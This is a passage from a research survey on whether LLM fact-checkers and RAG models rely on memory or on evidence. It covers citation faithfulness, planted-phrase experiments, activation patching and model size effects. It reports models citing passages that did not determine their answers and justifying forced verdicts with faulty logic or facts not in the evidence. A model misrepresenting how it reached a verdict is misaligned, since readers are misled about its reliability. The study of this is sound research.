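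Mo and colleagues tried something similar but left the comparison to the model. They had Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B answer from memory, then gave them that answer along with the altered trials. In a separate test, another model flagged implausible or dangerous evidence. Both methods made the models somewhat more likely to detect the problem and slightly more likely to answer "uncertain", but the models still tended to accept the trials. It may therefore be more useful to show a warning to the reader than to the model.

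Abstaining is the simpler alternative, and it can be expensive. On FutureBench's later events, the Verify prompt cut Claude 3.7 Sonnet's adoption of false answers from 71.6 to 60.9 percent, almost entirely through abstention. It also cut correct answers with true passages from 71.6 to 56.0 percent. If avoiding a false answer is worth as much as giving a correct one, this trade is worthwhile only when more than about 59 percent of the retrieved passages are false:

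15.6 / (15.6 + 10.7) = 0.59

If a false answer does five times as much harm as a correct answer does good, the threshold falls to about 23 percent. A medical service might accept that trade, while a general search tool with mostly reliable sources would lose more than it gained.

A test of abstention should therefore include evidence that settles the question as well as evidence that doesn't. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) does this by pairing a sufficient passage with a nearly identical one that lacks the crucial information. Some of its sufficient passages contradict real-world knowledge, and the model is still supposed to follow them.

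## When the explanation credits evidence that did not decide the verdict

A verifier that has memorized that Queen formed in London may label that claim "supported" and cite a passage that agrees. The citation is correct, but it is faithful only if the passage influenced the verdict, and otherwise it is a post-rationalization.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) applies this distinction to citations. It also covers models that recall the answer but cite a passage that merely mentions it. If the verifier cited a passage about a concert in London, for example, a careful reader would notice the mistake.

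Automatic citation checks usually rely on an entailment model, a program that predicts whether one text implies another. Such a program can find incorrect citations, but it cannot show how the verifier reached its answer.

### Planting the answer in another document

Wallat and colleagues reasoned that irrelevant text shouldn't change a faithful citation. They tested this in four steps:

1. A model answers a question from five retrieved passages and cites them.
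2. The researchers take a short cited phrase from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", and append it to a different document.
3. The model answers the question again with the altered document among its passages.
4. The researchers check whether the model now cites the altered document for that phrase.

They tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to give answers with citations, on real users' questions from the Natural Questions dataset (NQ). When they appended the phrase to a random document, the model cited that document in 12 percent of cases. The rate was 57 percent for documents that the model had judged relevant but not cited, and 55 percent for documents that it had cited for something else. These rates cover only the 63 to 70 percent of new answers that repeated the original phrase.

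The paper describes the result as up to 57 percent of citations lacking faithfulness, but the experiment measured how often the model accepted a misleading document that the researchers had made and planted. It didn't measure how many of the model's ordinary citations point to passages it didn't use.

### Repeating the test with a control

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model. They planted four consecutive words from the model's answer and required exactly one citation per sentence. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the Ledger article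 was still available.

They also ran a control without the planted words, because a model might cite the altered document anyway. The effect of planting is the difference between the two rates:

Effect = P(cited with planted words) − P(cited without them)

The control matters most when the researchers plant the words in a passage that the answer already cites for another sentence. Without the planted words, Qwen cited these passages somewhere in its answer 100 percent of the time, because the researchers had selected them for being cited. The rate of 79 to 90 percent with the planted words is therefore not by itself evidence of severe post-rationalization. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations attached to the sentence they had copied from, planting raised the rate by 10.6 to 19.7 points. Wallat and colleagues describe looking for citations attached to the original phrase, so this problem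 may not affect their 55 percent.

The main test added the words to retrieved passages that the model had not cited. The control rate is zero because removing the words restores the original prompt, and the model gives its original answer. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each model moved its citation to the altered passage. Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search are versions of Qwen2.5-7B that other researchers trained to search for information, using reinforcement learning that mainly rewarded correct final answers.

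| Questions | Qwen2.5-7B | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

Training the models to search did not consistently improve their citations. The only statistically clear difference from the original model was on RAGTruth, where R-Search did 3.0 points worse. Khan and Bhuyan point out that the training reward did not depend on which passage a model cited, so it did not encourage better citations. But the study could reliably detect only changes of about 7 points or more. It also gave every model the same five passages and turned off searching, so the search models were tested under conditions unlike those in their training. Search-R1 declined to answer 52 percent of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37 percent for the original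 model.

Qwen's lower rates don't show that it cites more faithfully than Command R+, because Qwen could give only one citation per sentence. To cite the altered document, it had to drop its original source, whereas Command R+ could cite several documents for one phrase and so could add the altered document while keeping the original.

In some cases, a model that moves its citation may also be following its instructions, since it was told to answer only from the passages and the passage it now cites does contain the words the researchers added. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this but did not check by hand how often it happens.

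A moved citation also doesn't show that the answer came from memory. Qwen may have read the Ledger article both times and attached the wrong number the second time. The planting test shows that a few matching words can determine a citation. Finding out where the answer came from requires changing the fact itself.

### Answers from memory that still carry citations

Abbas and colleagues changed the fact itself, replacing a value, usually a date, throughout the retrieved passages and asking the question again. A model that repeats the original value can't have taken it from the edited passages. Six small open models repeated the original value for 1.2 to 15.7 percent of the claims whose source the researchers could determine.

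They then checked whether those claims had citations. On the four models with at least 3 billion parameters, 187 of the 199 claims from memory (94 percent) had citations, as did 95 percent of the claims that followed the passages. A reader therefore couldn't tell the two apart by checking for a citation. In one case, the edited passages gave the year of the film *Smokey and the Bandit* as 1952. Qwen2.5-7B wrote 1977, the true year, and cited three of the passages.

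Those citations are incorrect as well as unfaithful, because the cited passages contradict the answer. An entailment model comparing each claim with its cited passage should find them easily, but on Qwen2.5-7B it had a ROC-AUC of 53, close to the 50 expected from guessing.

Abbas and colleagues explain this by saying that a model answering from memory picks a passage that agrees with what it has written. That can't be the reason in this experiment, since none of the 35 claims decided from memory had a cited passage containing the remembered value. The entailment model more likely failed to detect a changed date in a passage that otherwise matched. But the explanation fits ordinary use, where the passages haven't been edited. If the verifier remembers London and the passage contains London, even a perfect entailment model will approve the citation.

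The share of answers from memory depends on how the researchers edit the passages. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was 4.6 percent when they moved dates by two to five years, 8.2 percent with their default edits of 18 to 40 years, and 16.3 percent with edits of 120 to 200 years. Part of this share therefore comes from the model sensibly rejecting absurd dates. An earlier version of the test gave 18.7 percent instead of 8.2 because the researchers had edited the text of the passages but left the true value in some titles, where the model could read it.

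### How a model decides to cite

In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) examined the internal workings of Llama 3.1 8B to find the computation that produces a citation. They asked each question twice, once with a relevant document such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda" and once with an irrelevant one. The prompt told the model to cite the document only if it had used it.

They then copied the model's internal values from one run into the other, one location at a time, and measured how this changed its preference for starting a citation over ending the sentence. This technique is called activation patching. They scored each location as follows:

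Score = (patched − irrelevant) / (relevant − irrelevant)

"Relevant" and "irrelevant" are the model's preferences for citing in the two original runs, and "patched" is its preference after values from the relevant run are copied into the irrelevant one. A score of 1 means the copied values fully restored the preference for citing, and 0 means they had no effect.

One important location was the word "Uganda" in the question, where copying values between runs could restore or remove the citation even though the question was worded the same in both. Van Dort and Heuss infer that the model marks a name in the question when the document also contains it, and that this mark later helps trigger a citation. The model's representation of the answer, "Kampala", was not among the strongest influences. We might expect that representation to matter more if the model cited a document because it had taken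 its answer from that document.

Strengthening the components involved in citing by 20 percent made the model produce more than 90 percent of the citations it had wrongly left out, with almost no effect on whether its answers were right. This suggests that citing and answering are partly separate processes.

The evidence for that separation is incomplete because the researchers did not trace how the model produced its answers. Their irrelevant documents also seem to have been about other subjects, so checking whether the document mentioned Uganda was enough to complete the task correctly. A document about Uganda that didn't name its capital would better test whether the model cites a document only because the name matches.

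Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, ignore the model's own citations and look for the documents that influenced its words. Their method, MIRAGE, first compares the probabilities that the model gives to possible next tokens with and without the documents:

mᵢ = KL(P with documents ‖ P without documents)

KL measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and mᵢ is that difference for the i-th token of the answer. If mᵢ is high, the documents affected the model's choice of that token. MIRAGE then finds the words in the documents that had the most influence by using gradients, which estimate how much a small change in each input would alter the output. It cites the documents containing those words.

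MIRAGE's attributions sometimes differ from the citations a model writes. Zephyr 7B, a small open model, answered a question about library alarms by writing that entering a code on a keypad can prevent false alarms. It cited a document about home security, and an entailment model accepted the citation. But the document only describes using the code to stop a siren that has already gone off, and MIRAGE found no document with a strong influence on the sentence. In another answer to the same question, Zephyr left two sentences uncited, although MIRAGE traced them to a document about library books. A missing citation is therefore not a reliable sign that the model answered from memory.

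MIRAGE's results matched human judgments 83.4 percent of the time in a test across five languages, without being adjusted to human examples. But the human judges decided whether a document supported an answer, not whether it had influenced the model, so the match doesn't confirm that MIRAGE found the real source of the answer. Qi and colleagues tested only models with up to 7 billion parameters.

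### Asking the model where its answer came from

Another approach is to ask the model whether its answer came from the document or from its own knowledge. *Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) found that, at least on simple questions, the model doesn't respond by comparing its answer with the document when asked and crediting the document if they match.

Researchers gave four open models a one-sentence document and a question such as "What is the capital of France?" A language model's key-value cache stores intermediate results for the text it has processed. After each model answered, but before they asked for the source of its answer, the researchers replaced the cached results for the document with those for a different one. The models could quote the new document, but their reports of the source never changed.

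They then left the document unchanged and replaced the stored results for the question and answer. For example, a model that had answered "Paris" after reading an irrelevant sentence about snow would normally report using its own knowledge. When the researchers inserted results from a run with the document "The capital of France is Paris", it reported using the document. Every report in this test changed to match the inserted results, although the wording of the question and answer did not change.

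The models' reports therefore depended on something that happened while they answered. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants models to describe their sources truthfully, but it doesn't show that the reports are reliable, because the researchers kept only the runs in which the model's first answer and report were as expected. They also could not determine whether the stored results record that the model used the document or only that a suitable document was available. When a model could answer from memory that Paris is the capital of France but is also given a document containing that fact, it reports the document as its source, and we can't tell whether that report is true.

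### When memory and evidence each suffice

One might argue that crediting evidence that did not decide the verdict does no harm. A historian who remembers where Queen formed can still cite a biography without seeming dishonest. Readers mostly want a reason to believe the verdict, and a good passage gives them one whether or not the verifier relied on it.

An explanation can reasonably cite a reliable passage as support for a verdict, even if the verifier decided from memory. It is harder to defend an explanation that says the passage led to the verdict, because that describes how the verifier decided and may be false. A reader who sees many such explanations could conclude that the verifier reads its evidence carefully, and so trust it on claims where its memory is wrong.

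The reply also fails when the passages disagree. Suppose four passages say Manchester and one says London. A verifier that starts from memory can return "supported" and cite the one that says London. The citation is correct, but the reader won't learn that most of the passages contradicted the verdict. This is a realistic concern because Xie and colleagues found that GPT-4 tended to favor its remembered answer when its passages conflicted.

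It is also hard to say what caused the verdict when memory and evidence are each enough to produce it. If we remove the passage, the verifier can still answer from memory, and the reverse would be true if we could remove the memory. A test that removes one at a time would find that neither made a difference. This affects MIRAGE, which may find no influential document when the model would have given the same answer without one. Abbas and colleagues found that measuring the effect of removing single passages was only slightly better than guessing at identifying answers from memory, with ROC-AUC scores of 54 to 67. They think repeated information in the passages is one reason.

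A more useful question is whether the answer would have changed if the passage had said something else. Abbas and colleagues found 220 claims where Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original value without any passages. When they edited the passages to give a false value, the model adopted it in 191 cases and repeated its own in 29. In the 191 cases, it seems fair to call a citation of the original passage faithful, because the passage could have changed the answer even though the model didn't need it. In the other 29, the passage would have supported the answer but could not have changed it.

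A reader can't run this test, and nobody has found a dependable substitute. Abbas and colleagues compared ten ways to detect answers from memory without editing the passages. The best measured how much the passages changed the model's probabilities at the disputed value, and averaged a ROC-AUC of 79. But this measure mostly reflects what a model already knew. For Qwen2.5-7B, the score fell to 65 on claims it could answer unaided. When the researchers tested automatic warnings based on their own version of this signal, more than half were wrong for every model.

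### Do verifiers do the same?

These studies all concern question answering, and unfaithful citations could be more or less common in fact-checking. A model answering a question can find a citation by matching words, because the answer usually appears in the passage, but a verdict such as "refuted" doesn't appear in the evidence. A verifier could still match words from the claim, which would probably work when the evidence supports the claim. But a passage that refutes the London claim might mention only Manchester, and a verifier looking for "London" could cite the concert passage instead.

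Some evidence from fact-checking shows that models can justify a verdict they did not reach from the evidence. *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026) tested LLaDA, a diffusion model, which fills in words over several steps instead of writing from left to right. It usually settled on a verdict in the first few steps and completed the justification afterwards. The researchers then forced a wrong verdict and had the model write the justification. In 44 percent of cases, the justification contradicted the false verdict. In 37 percent, it defended the false verdict with faulty logic, and in 13 percent with facts that were not in the evidence. Because the researchers imposed the false verdict, the experiment doesn't show how often a verdict comes from memory. Unlike LLaDA, most verifiers write from left to right and can discuss the evidence before giving a verdict.

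A system may score higher on common measures of citation quality if it starts with the verdict. *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) describes a system that writes fact-checking articles. When the system received the verdict before writing, its citation precision rose from 0.051 to 0.210 and its citation recall from 0.138 to 0.304. A measure of how well its articles matched those of professional fact-checkers barely changed, from 0.298 to 0.311. Starting with the verdict is reasonable when someone has already checked the claim, but a verifier that took its verdict from memory and then wrote to fit it might get a similar improvement in its citation scores.

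The rules in existing systems don't prevent a model from crediting evidence that did not decide its verdict. The prompt in *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (2025) requires the model to take its facts from numbered sources, but calls for the most likely verdict "according to your best knowledge". A model could treat that phrase as permission to use its memory. Pavlíček and colleagues have their verifier name the passages it relies on, and software rejects a definite verdict if, for example, the verifier doesn't report that the evidence covers the claim. A verifier that gets the answer from memory and finds a suitable passage can pass every check.

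Verifiers sometimes reach verdicts that their evidence can't explain. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), researchers replaced the evidence for 300 claims with passages written for other claims. A 9-billion-parameter model still gave a definite verdict on 43 of them, and 27 of those verdicts were correct. These could have come from memory, from the wording of the claim, or from a passage that happened to be relevant. The same doubt applies to the verifiers that cited a new sentence after Deng and colleagues deleted the sentence cited first.

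No published study appears to measure both the source of a verifier's verdict and the source its explanation credits on the same claims. PAVE leaves out explanations, and the main FutureBench tests ask only for final answers. The direct evidence for the full failure therefore comes from question answering, mainly from the experiment by Abbas and colleagues. Verifiers plausibly behave similarly, since many use the same kinds of models, but no one can say how often.

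Researchers could measure this by combining existing methods. They would first ask a verifier several times for its verdict on each claim without evidence, and keep the claims with a stable answer. The verifier would then judge each of these claims with evidence that people have confirmed is sufficient, and explain its verdict with citations. Next, the researchers would edit the evidence to support the opposite verdict, and ask the verifier to judge the claim again. The edits would need to be plausible and cover every passage and title that contains the fact.

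People who don't know the prior verdict would read each new explanation and record what it credits. If the edited evidence contradicts the prior verdict, there are four main outcomes:

| New verdict | Explanation credits the evidence | Explanation credits memory |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the evidence | Verdict and explanation both rest on the evidence | Explanation wrongly credits memory |
| Follows memory | The full failure: override with a false explanation | Override, accurately explained |

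The researchers would also have to rule out other causes. Asking the verifier to restate the edited passage would identify cases where it misread the evidence. Rerunning the verifier on the original evidence would show how often its verdict changes by chance.

The most informative claims would be those where the original evidence agrees with the prior verdict, because they include the cases that no reader can detect. If the verifier cites a passage for "supported" and keeps that verdict after the passage is changed to contradict the claim, the original citation was correct but probably did not affect the verdict.

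## Whether larger models follow the evidence more closely

Many of the models in these experiments are small, with about 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the failures might disappear in larger ones. Some researchers report that larger models handle conflicting evidence better, some that size makes no reliable difference, and others that larger models are easier to mislead. Their findings differ partly because they score the answers differently.

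### Why size can push both ways

A larger model usually remembers more facts, so it has more that may conflict with the evidence. But it also tends to read better and follow instructions more closely, which should help it use the evidence.

*Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* found both effects in open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers told the models to answer only from a passage, or to say "I don't know" if it lacked the answer. When given one set of true passages containing the answer, Llama 3.2 1B answered correctly 21.5 percent of the time and Llama 3.1 70B did so 85.5 percent of the time. But when the passage lacked the answer, the larger models in most families were more likely to give the right answer anyway, apparently from memory.

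A model's size also changes how often its memory conflicts with the evidence. Suppose there are only two possible verdicts, and a small model's memory is right on 60 of 100 claims while a larger model's is right on 80. If all the evidence is correct, the small model has 40 conflicts and the larger one has 20. If all the evidence is false, they have 60 and 80. If both models override the evidence in 30 percent of conflicts, the small model does so 12 times and the larger one 6 times when the evidence is correct, but 18 and 24 times when it is false. A test that counted overrides with only one kind of evidence would find a size effect even though both models were equally inclined to override the evidence.

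### Llama 3 at four sizes

PAVE, which gives models both correct and false evidence, avoids this problem because it counts only conflicts and scores the two kinds separately. Sun and colleagues used it to compare Llama 3 models with 1, 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. The margin, which is high when a model corrects its wrong verdicts and keeps its right ones, rose with size, from negative values for the 1B and 3B models to 0.50 for the 70B model.

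Persistence, the share of right verdicts a model keeps when shown false evidence, fell between the 3B and 8B models and recovered at 70B. The correction rate also rose markedly at 70B. The 70B model seems better than the 8B model at telling good evidence from bad, since a general shift towards memory or towards the evidence would have raised one rate and lowered the other.

Sun and colleagues attribute the persistence of the two smallest models to sticking rigidly to wrong prior verdicts. But a model that never changed its verdict would have a margin of zero, so the negative margins show that these models did respond to what they read. Persistence could drop at 8B because the model reads better, since a model has to understand a false passage to be misled by it. The study doesn't test this explanation.

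It's hard to say how large the improvement at 70B was, because the discussion of size and the main comparison may use different scales. The main comparison gives Llama 3 8B a margin of −0.661, but the discussion of size describes only the 1B and 3B margins as negative. If the 70B model's 0.50 is a single margin, its correction and persistence rates add up to 150 percent, for example 75 percent each. If it's the sum of the margins for confident and uncertain claims, as in the main comparison, the average margin is only 0.25. The sum would still be higher than the best score in the main comparison, which was 0.235 for DeepSeek-V3, a model with more than 600 billion parameters.

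The 1B and 3B models came from a different Meta release, Llama 3.2, so they probably differed from the others in training as well as size. Each model's correction rate also covers only the claims it got wrong from memory. If the 70B model made fewer of these errors, they may have been on harder claims.

### When larger models seem easier to mislead

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024) concluded in *ConflictBank* that larger models are more susceptible to conflicting knowledge. They compared twelve models from the Gemma, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen1.5 series, ranging from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters.

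The researchers took facts from Wikidata, a public database, replaced one item in each, and had Llama 3 70B write passages supporting the altered facts. For example, Anne Hathaway received a Primetime Emmy Award, but the altered passage says she won the Hugo Award for science fiction. The tested model chose from several options, including "uncertain". The researchers kept only questions that the model had answered correctly both from memory and with a true passage.

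They then measured Longpre and colleagues' memorization ratio, which rises as a model keeps its remembered answer more often. When models received only the altered passage, every ratio was below 50 percent. When the models also received a passage supporting the remembered answer, every ratio rose above 50 percent, but larger models in the same series had lower ratios. In the Llama 2 series, the average ratio fell by 5.12 percent from 7B to 13B and by another 6.37 percent at 70B.

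The claim about susceptibility rests on this second test. Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) repeat it in *MILLSTONE* without mentioning that the models were given a passage supporting each answer. That omission matters because a model that chooses the Hugo Award is following its evidence just as much as one that chooses the Emmy. The larger models showed less of what Xie and colleagues called confirmation bias, a preference for the passage that agrees with the model's memory. Less of this bias could help a verifier whose memory is wrong, but ConflictBank can't test that because it uses only questions the model already answered correctly.

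Some of the conflicts are not contradictions. For example, a person can win both an Emmy and a Hugo. ConflictBank deliberately includes passages about future events and about different people with the same name, so a question that doesn't give the year or identify the person can have two reasonable answers. When Su and colleagues added these details to the questions, the memorization ratio of Llama 3 70B fell from 67.52 to 8.31 percent. The altered passage then fit the question better, so a low ratio can be a sign of careful reading.

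The order of the passages also mattered. With the altered passage last, ConflictBank found a ratio of 56.44 percent for Llama 2 7B and 38.97 percent for Llama 2 70B. Xie and colleagues found 33.3 percent for Llama 2 7B with the opposing passage last. The gap between the two studies on the 7B model, about 23 percentage points, is larger than the gap of about 17 points between ConflictBank's 7B and 70B models.

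### When models must use only the passage

FaithEval tells models to use only the information in the passage. Ming and colleagues found that larger models in the same family were better at replying "unknown" when the passage lacked the answer. Llama 3.1 70B did so 10.3 percentage points more often than the smaller Llama 3.1, and the larger Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models also did better than their smaller versions. But Phi-3-medium, with 14 billion parameters, said "unknown" only 7.4 percent of the time when the answer was missing, even though it correctly answered 75.8 percent of the questions with their original passages, close to the best score of 80.1 percent.

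The task with false passages uses school science questions. GPT-4o answered 96.3 percent of them correctly from memory but gave the passage's false answer only 47.5 percent of the time. People scored 95 percent on a subset, so the answers were apparently clear from the passages. Ming and colleagues conclude that larger models are not necessarily more faithful. GPT-4o's score is weak evidence about the effect of size, because they describe the model only as "allegedly" larger. Its high accuracy from memory also meant that nearly every passage conflicted with the answer it would otherwise have given, while a less accurate model would have had fewer conflicts.

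*Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* pairs the same questions with true and counterfactual passages, which helps to separate reading ability from memory. The table shows how often, in percent, Llama models gave the answer stated in each kind of passage. The last column shows how often they abstained when the passage lacked the answer, averaged over all four parts of the test.

| Model | True passage | Counterfactual passage | Abstained when the answer was missing |
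|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 21.49 | 6.19 | 51.18 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 57.65 | 18.20 | 77.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.45 | 29.58 | 51.27 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85.46 | 30.34 | 70.79 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.35 | 34.51 | 67.44 |

Up to 8B parameters, the larger models followed both true and counterfactual passages more often. Llama 3.1 70B followed each kind only about one percentage point more often than the 8B model, so the extra size did little to close the gap between them. Memory may not explain the whole gap, since the counterfactual passages may have been difficult for some other reason. No model in the study followed more than 54.24 percent of them, and even Qwen3-0.6B, which has presumably memorized much less than a 70B model, followed only 43.62 percent.

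The results on missing answers agree with FaithEval's. Llama 3.1 70B abstained more reliably than the 8B model, and Gemma 2 improved from 48.57 percent at 9B to 65.86 percent at 27B. But Qwen3, with its reasoning mode off, abstained less often as size increased, on 81.56 percent of these questions at 8B, 73.77 percent at 14B and 66.18 percent at 32B.

The 8B Qwen3 model was more cautious in general, since it also abstained on 26.62 percent of the questions whose passage contained the answer, compared with 8.09 percent for the 32B model. A stricter score requires a model to answer a question correctly when the passage contains the answer and abstain when it doesn't. The 8B model scored 50.58 percent and the 32B model 51.70 percent, so the larger model was hardly better at judging when to answer. Llama 3.1 improved more with size, from 33.43 percent at 8B to 50.11 percent at 70B.

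### Right answers that the passage doesn't support

The same study measures leakage, the share of questions that a model answers correctly although the passage lacks the answer. Leakage increased with size in most families, and the researchers suggest that larger models are more likely to rely on internal knowledge. But leakage depends on two things:

Leakage = P(answers) × P(correct, given that it answers)

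Suppose two models are told to abstain when a passage doesn't settle the question, and each still answers 30 of 100 such questions. If the smaller model gets 6 right and the larger one gets 15 right, their leakage is 6 and 15 percent, even though they ignored the instruction equally often. A model can therefore have higher leakage just because it knows more.

Deciding from memory would still be a problem for a larger verifier. Its unsupported verdicts would more often be correct, so someone who checked only its accuracy would be less likely to notice that it had answered without evidence.

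### Reasoning before answering

Many recent models can write out their reasoning before they answer. The researchers tested twelve Qwen models with and without reasoning and counted each mode as a separate model, bringing the total to 39. Reasoning made ten of the twelve more likely to answer when the passage was insufficient. The rate of such answers rose from 33.82 to 56.39 percent for Qwen3-32B and from 27.85 to 56.56 percent for Qwen3.6-27B.

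They suggest that training may encourage models to answer too readily by rewarding correct answers and treating every abstention as a mistake. Reasoning did not make these two models less likely to follow a counterfactual passage. Qwen3-32B gave the passage's answer 47.79 percent of the time without reasoning and 48.17 percent with it, and Qwen3.6-27B rose from 47.41 to 54.24 percent. Their greater readiness to answer therefore doesn't show that reasoning made them rely more on memory.

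Qwen3.5-9B was one of the two exceptions. With reasoning, it answered only 17.32 percent of the questions it should have left open, and its strict score of 64.38 percent was the highest in the study. Qwen3.5-27B, three times its size, scored 34.64 percent with reasoning. Neither size nor reasoning alone predicts the result, even within one generation of models.

Ming and colleagues report that asking for step-by-step reasoning improved results on missing and conflicting answers. However, they prompted the model to give a brief answer first and its reasoning afterwards, so the written reasoning couldn't affect the first answer. They also counted a response as correct if it mentioned the expected answer anywhere, and a longer response has more chances to include "unknown". The result is therefore weak evidence about models that reason before answering.

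### Which disagreements are real

The table compares the size effects within model families, except for FaithEval's false passages, where the conclusion covers all the models tested.

| Study | Models | Instruction | What the researchers scored | Effect of larger size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Llama 3, 1B to 70B | Use the evidence and your own knowledge | Correcting wrong verdicts and keeping right ones | Better overall, with a drop in persistence at 8B |
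| Su and colleagues | Gemma, Llama 2, Llama 3, Qwen1.5 | Choose an answer | Choosing the remembered answer when each answer has a passage | Less often |
| Ming and colleagues, missing answers | Llama 3, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 | Use only the passage, or say "unknown" | Saying "unknown" | Better |
| Ming and colleagues, false passages | 18 chat models | Use only the passage | Giving the false answer | No reliable improvement |
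| *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, missing answers | Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen3 without reasoning | Use only the passage, or say "I don't know" | Abstaining | Better for Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, worse for Qwen3 from 8B to 32B |
| *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, counterfactual passages | Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | Use only the passage | Giving the passage's answer | Better up to 8B, then almost flat |

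Much of the apparent disagreement between PAVE and FaithEval comes from how they score answers. When a model keeps a true answer despite a false passage, PAVE counts it as a success and FaithEval counts it as a failure. If Llama 3 70B resists false evidence better than the 8B model, it should have a higher persistence rate on PAVE and score lower on FaithEval's false passages. But the tests also give different instructions, so the 70B model could do well on both by resisting false evidence when it is allowed to use its own knowledge and following the passage when it isn't.

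The disagreement between PAVE and ConflictBank may be real, because in both a model can keep a correct answer or abandon it for a false passage. Llama 3 70B kept its correct verdicts more often than the 8B model in PAVE, while ConflictBank's larger models chose their remembered answers less often. But PAVE supplies evidence for only one side, and ConflictBank's size effect appeared when models had evidence for both. Researchers could find out whether this difference matters by testing the same Llama models on the same claims, first with only the false passage and then with evidence for both sides.

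The contrast between Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 on missing answers is real, because the instruction, questions and scoring were the same for both. Replacing an 8B model with a larger one from the same family would have led to more appropriate abstentions with Llama and fewer with Qwen.

### Comparing different families

Comparisons across model families are even weaker evidence about the effect of size, because the models also differ in their data and training. In *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, four models of similar size answered without sufficient information at very different rates: 12.23 percent for Olmo-3-7B, 18.44 for Qwen3-8B without reasoning, 48.73 for Llama 3.1 8B and 51.43 for Gemma-2-9B. The 39-point gap between the lowest and highest rates is twice the difference between Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. Olmo had the lowest rate, but it also refused 48.38 percent of the questions it could have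 answered from its passages.

The ranking in PAVE's main comparison also doesn't match model size. Phi-4 had a better margin than the larger Qwen3-32B, and Mistral-7B had a better one than the slightly larger Llama 3 8B. The differences between models in Fact-Ablated Evaluation have the same limitation.

These within-family comparisons stop at about 70 billion parameters. Tests of leading closed models can't reliably extend them when developers don't publish the models' sizes. Triedman and Shmatikov gave nine leading models of 2025, including Claude Opus 4 and Grok 3, arguments about 107 contentious issues, and all nine changed their positions on many issues. Grok 3 scored 39.2 percent above the median for how readily it changed. Because the questions concern opinions, the results don't show how the models treat evidence about facts. FutureBench tests newer closed models such as GPT-5.1 on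 facts, but their resistance to false passages depended heavily on the prompt.

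## Claims about events after the model's training

Every language model has a knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. A verifier in daily use regularly has to check claims about later events. Its memory can still affect its verdicts on these claims, even though it has stored nothing about the events themselves. The model may have learned an older fact that contradicts the claim, or it may reject the claim just because the event is unfamiliar.

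### Three states of memory

The claim "The United States captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela, in January 2026" is true, but a model with a cutoff in 2024 can't have learned it. The table shows three ways such a model might judge the claim without evidence.

| State of memory | Reasoning | Prior verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated | Maduro is president and governs from Caracas, so the United States isn't holding him | Refuted |
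| Absent | Training data from 2024 can't settle what happened in 2026 | Not enough information |
| Default to "false" | No capture of Maduro is on record, so it didn't happen | Refuted |

A model's outdated memory was once correct, so it can be consistent with later evidence. For example, Maduro could govern Venezuela in 2024 and be a prisoner in 2026. Evidence with a date on it should therefore be enough to replace the memory.

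The default to "false" is a mistake in reasoning. Failing to remember an event counts against it only if the model would probably have remembered it had it happened. In terms of odds:

Odds of true, given no memory = Odds of true × P(no memory | true) / P(no memory | false)

If someone claimed that the United States had captured Maduro in 2015, a model's lack of any memory of it would be strong evidence against the claim, because the training data would almost certainly mention such an event. But a model with a 2024 cutoff would have no memory of a capture in 2026 whether or not it happened, so the lack of memory doesn't change the odds. The model may still assign the claim a low probability because countries rarely capture one another's presidents, but reliable evidence should easily outweigh that.

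Outdated memory and the default to "false" produce the same verdict here. Testing the model on a second claim, such as "Maduro chaired a cabinet meeting in Caracas in mid-January 2026", can show which is responsible. A model that relies on the outdated fact would probably treat this claim as plausible, while one that rejects any claim it doesn't recognise would reject this one too.

### True evidence about recent events

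Sun and colleagues covered recent events in a separate part of PAVE, their comparison of models' verdicts before and after seeing evidence. They collected claims from Wikipedia's "Current events" pages for 2024 and 2025 and took the evidence from the sources Wikipedia cites. They kept 3,995 true claims about events after the models' cutoffs, all of which the models had misjudged without evidence. The models could answer only "support" or "refute", so every wrong verdict was "refute".

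The second column of the table shows how often (in percent) each model was still wrong after it received the correct evidence. The other two columns show the share of its wrong prior verdicts that it had repeated in every run, first for the recent claims and then for PAVE's older ones. The last column is calculated from the published shares.

| Model | Still wrong with correct evidence | Errors repeated in every run, recent claims | Errors repeated in every run, older claims |
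|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 2.67 | 37.7 | 69.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 11.47 | 79.4 | 88.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 42.78 | 50.9 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 44.04 | 86.2 | 93.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.68 | 32.9 | 0.8 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 73.57 | 48.5 | 47.9 |
| Phi-4 | 75.45 | 94.9 | 33.5 |

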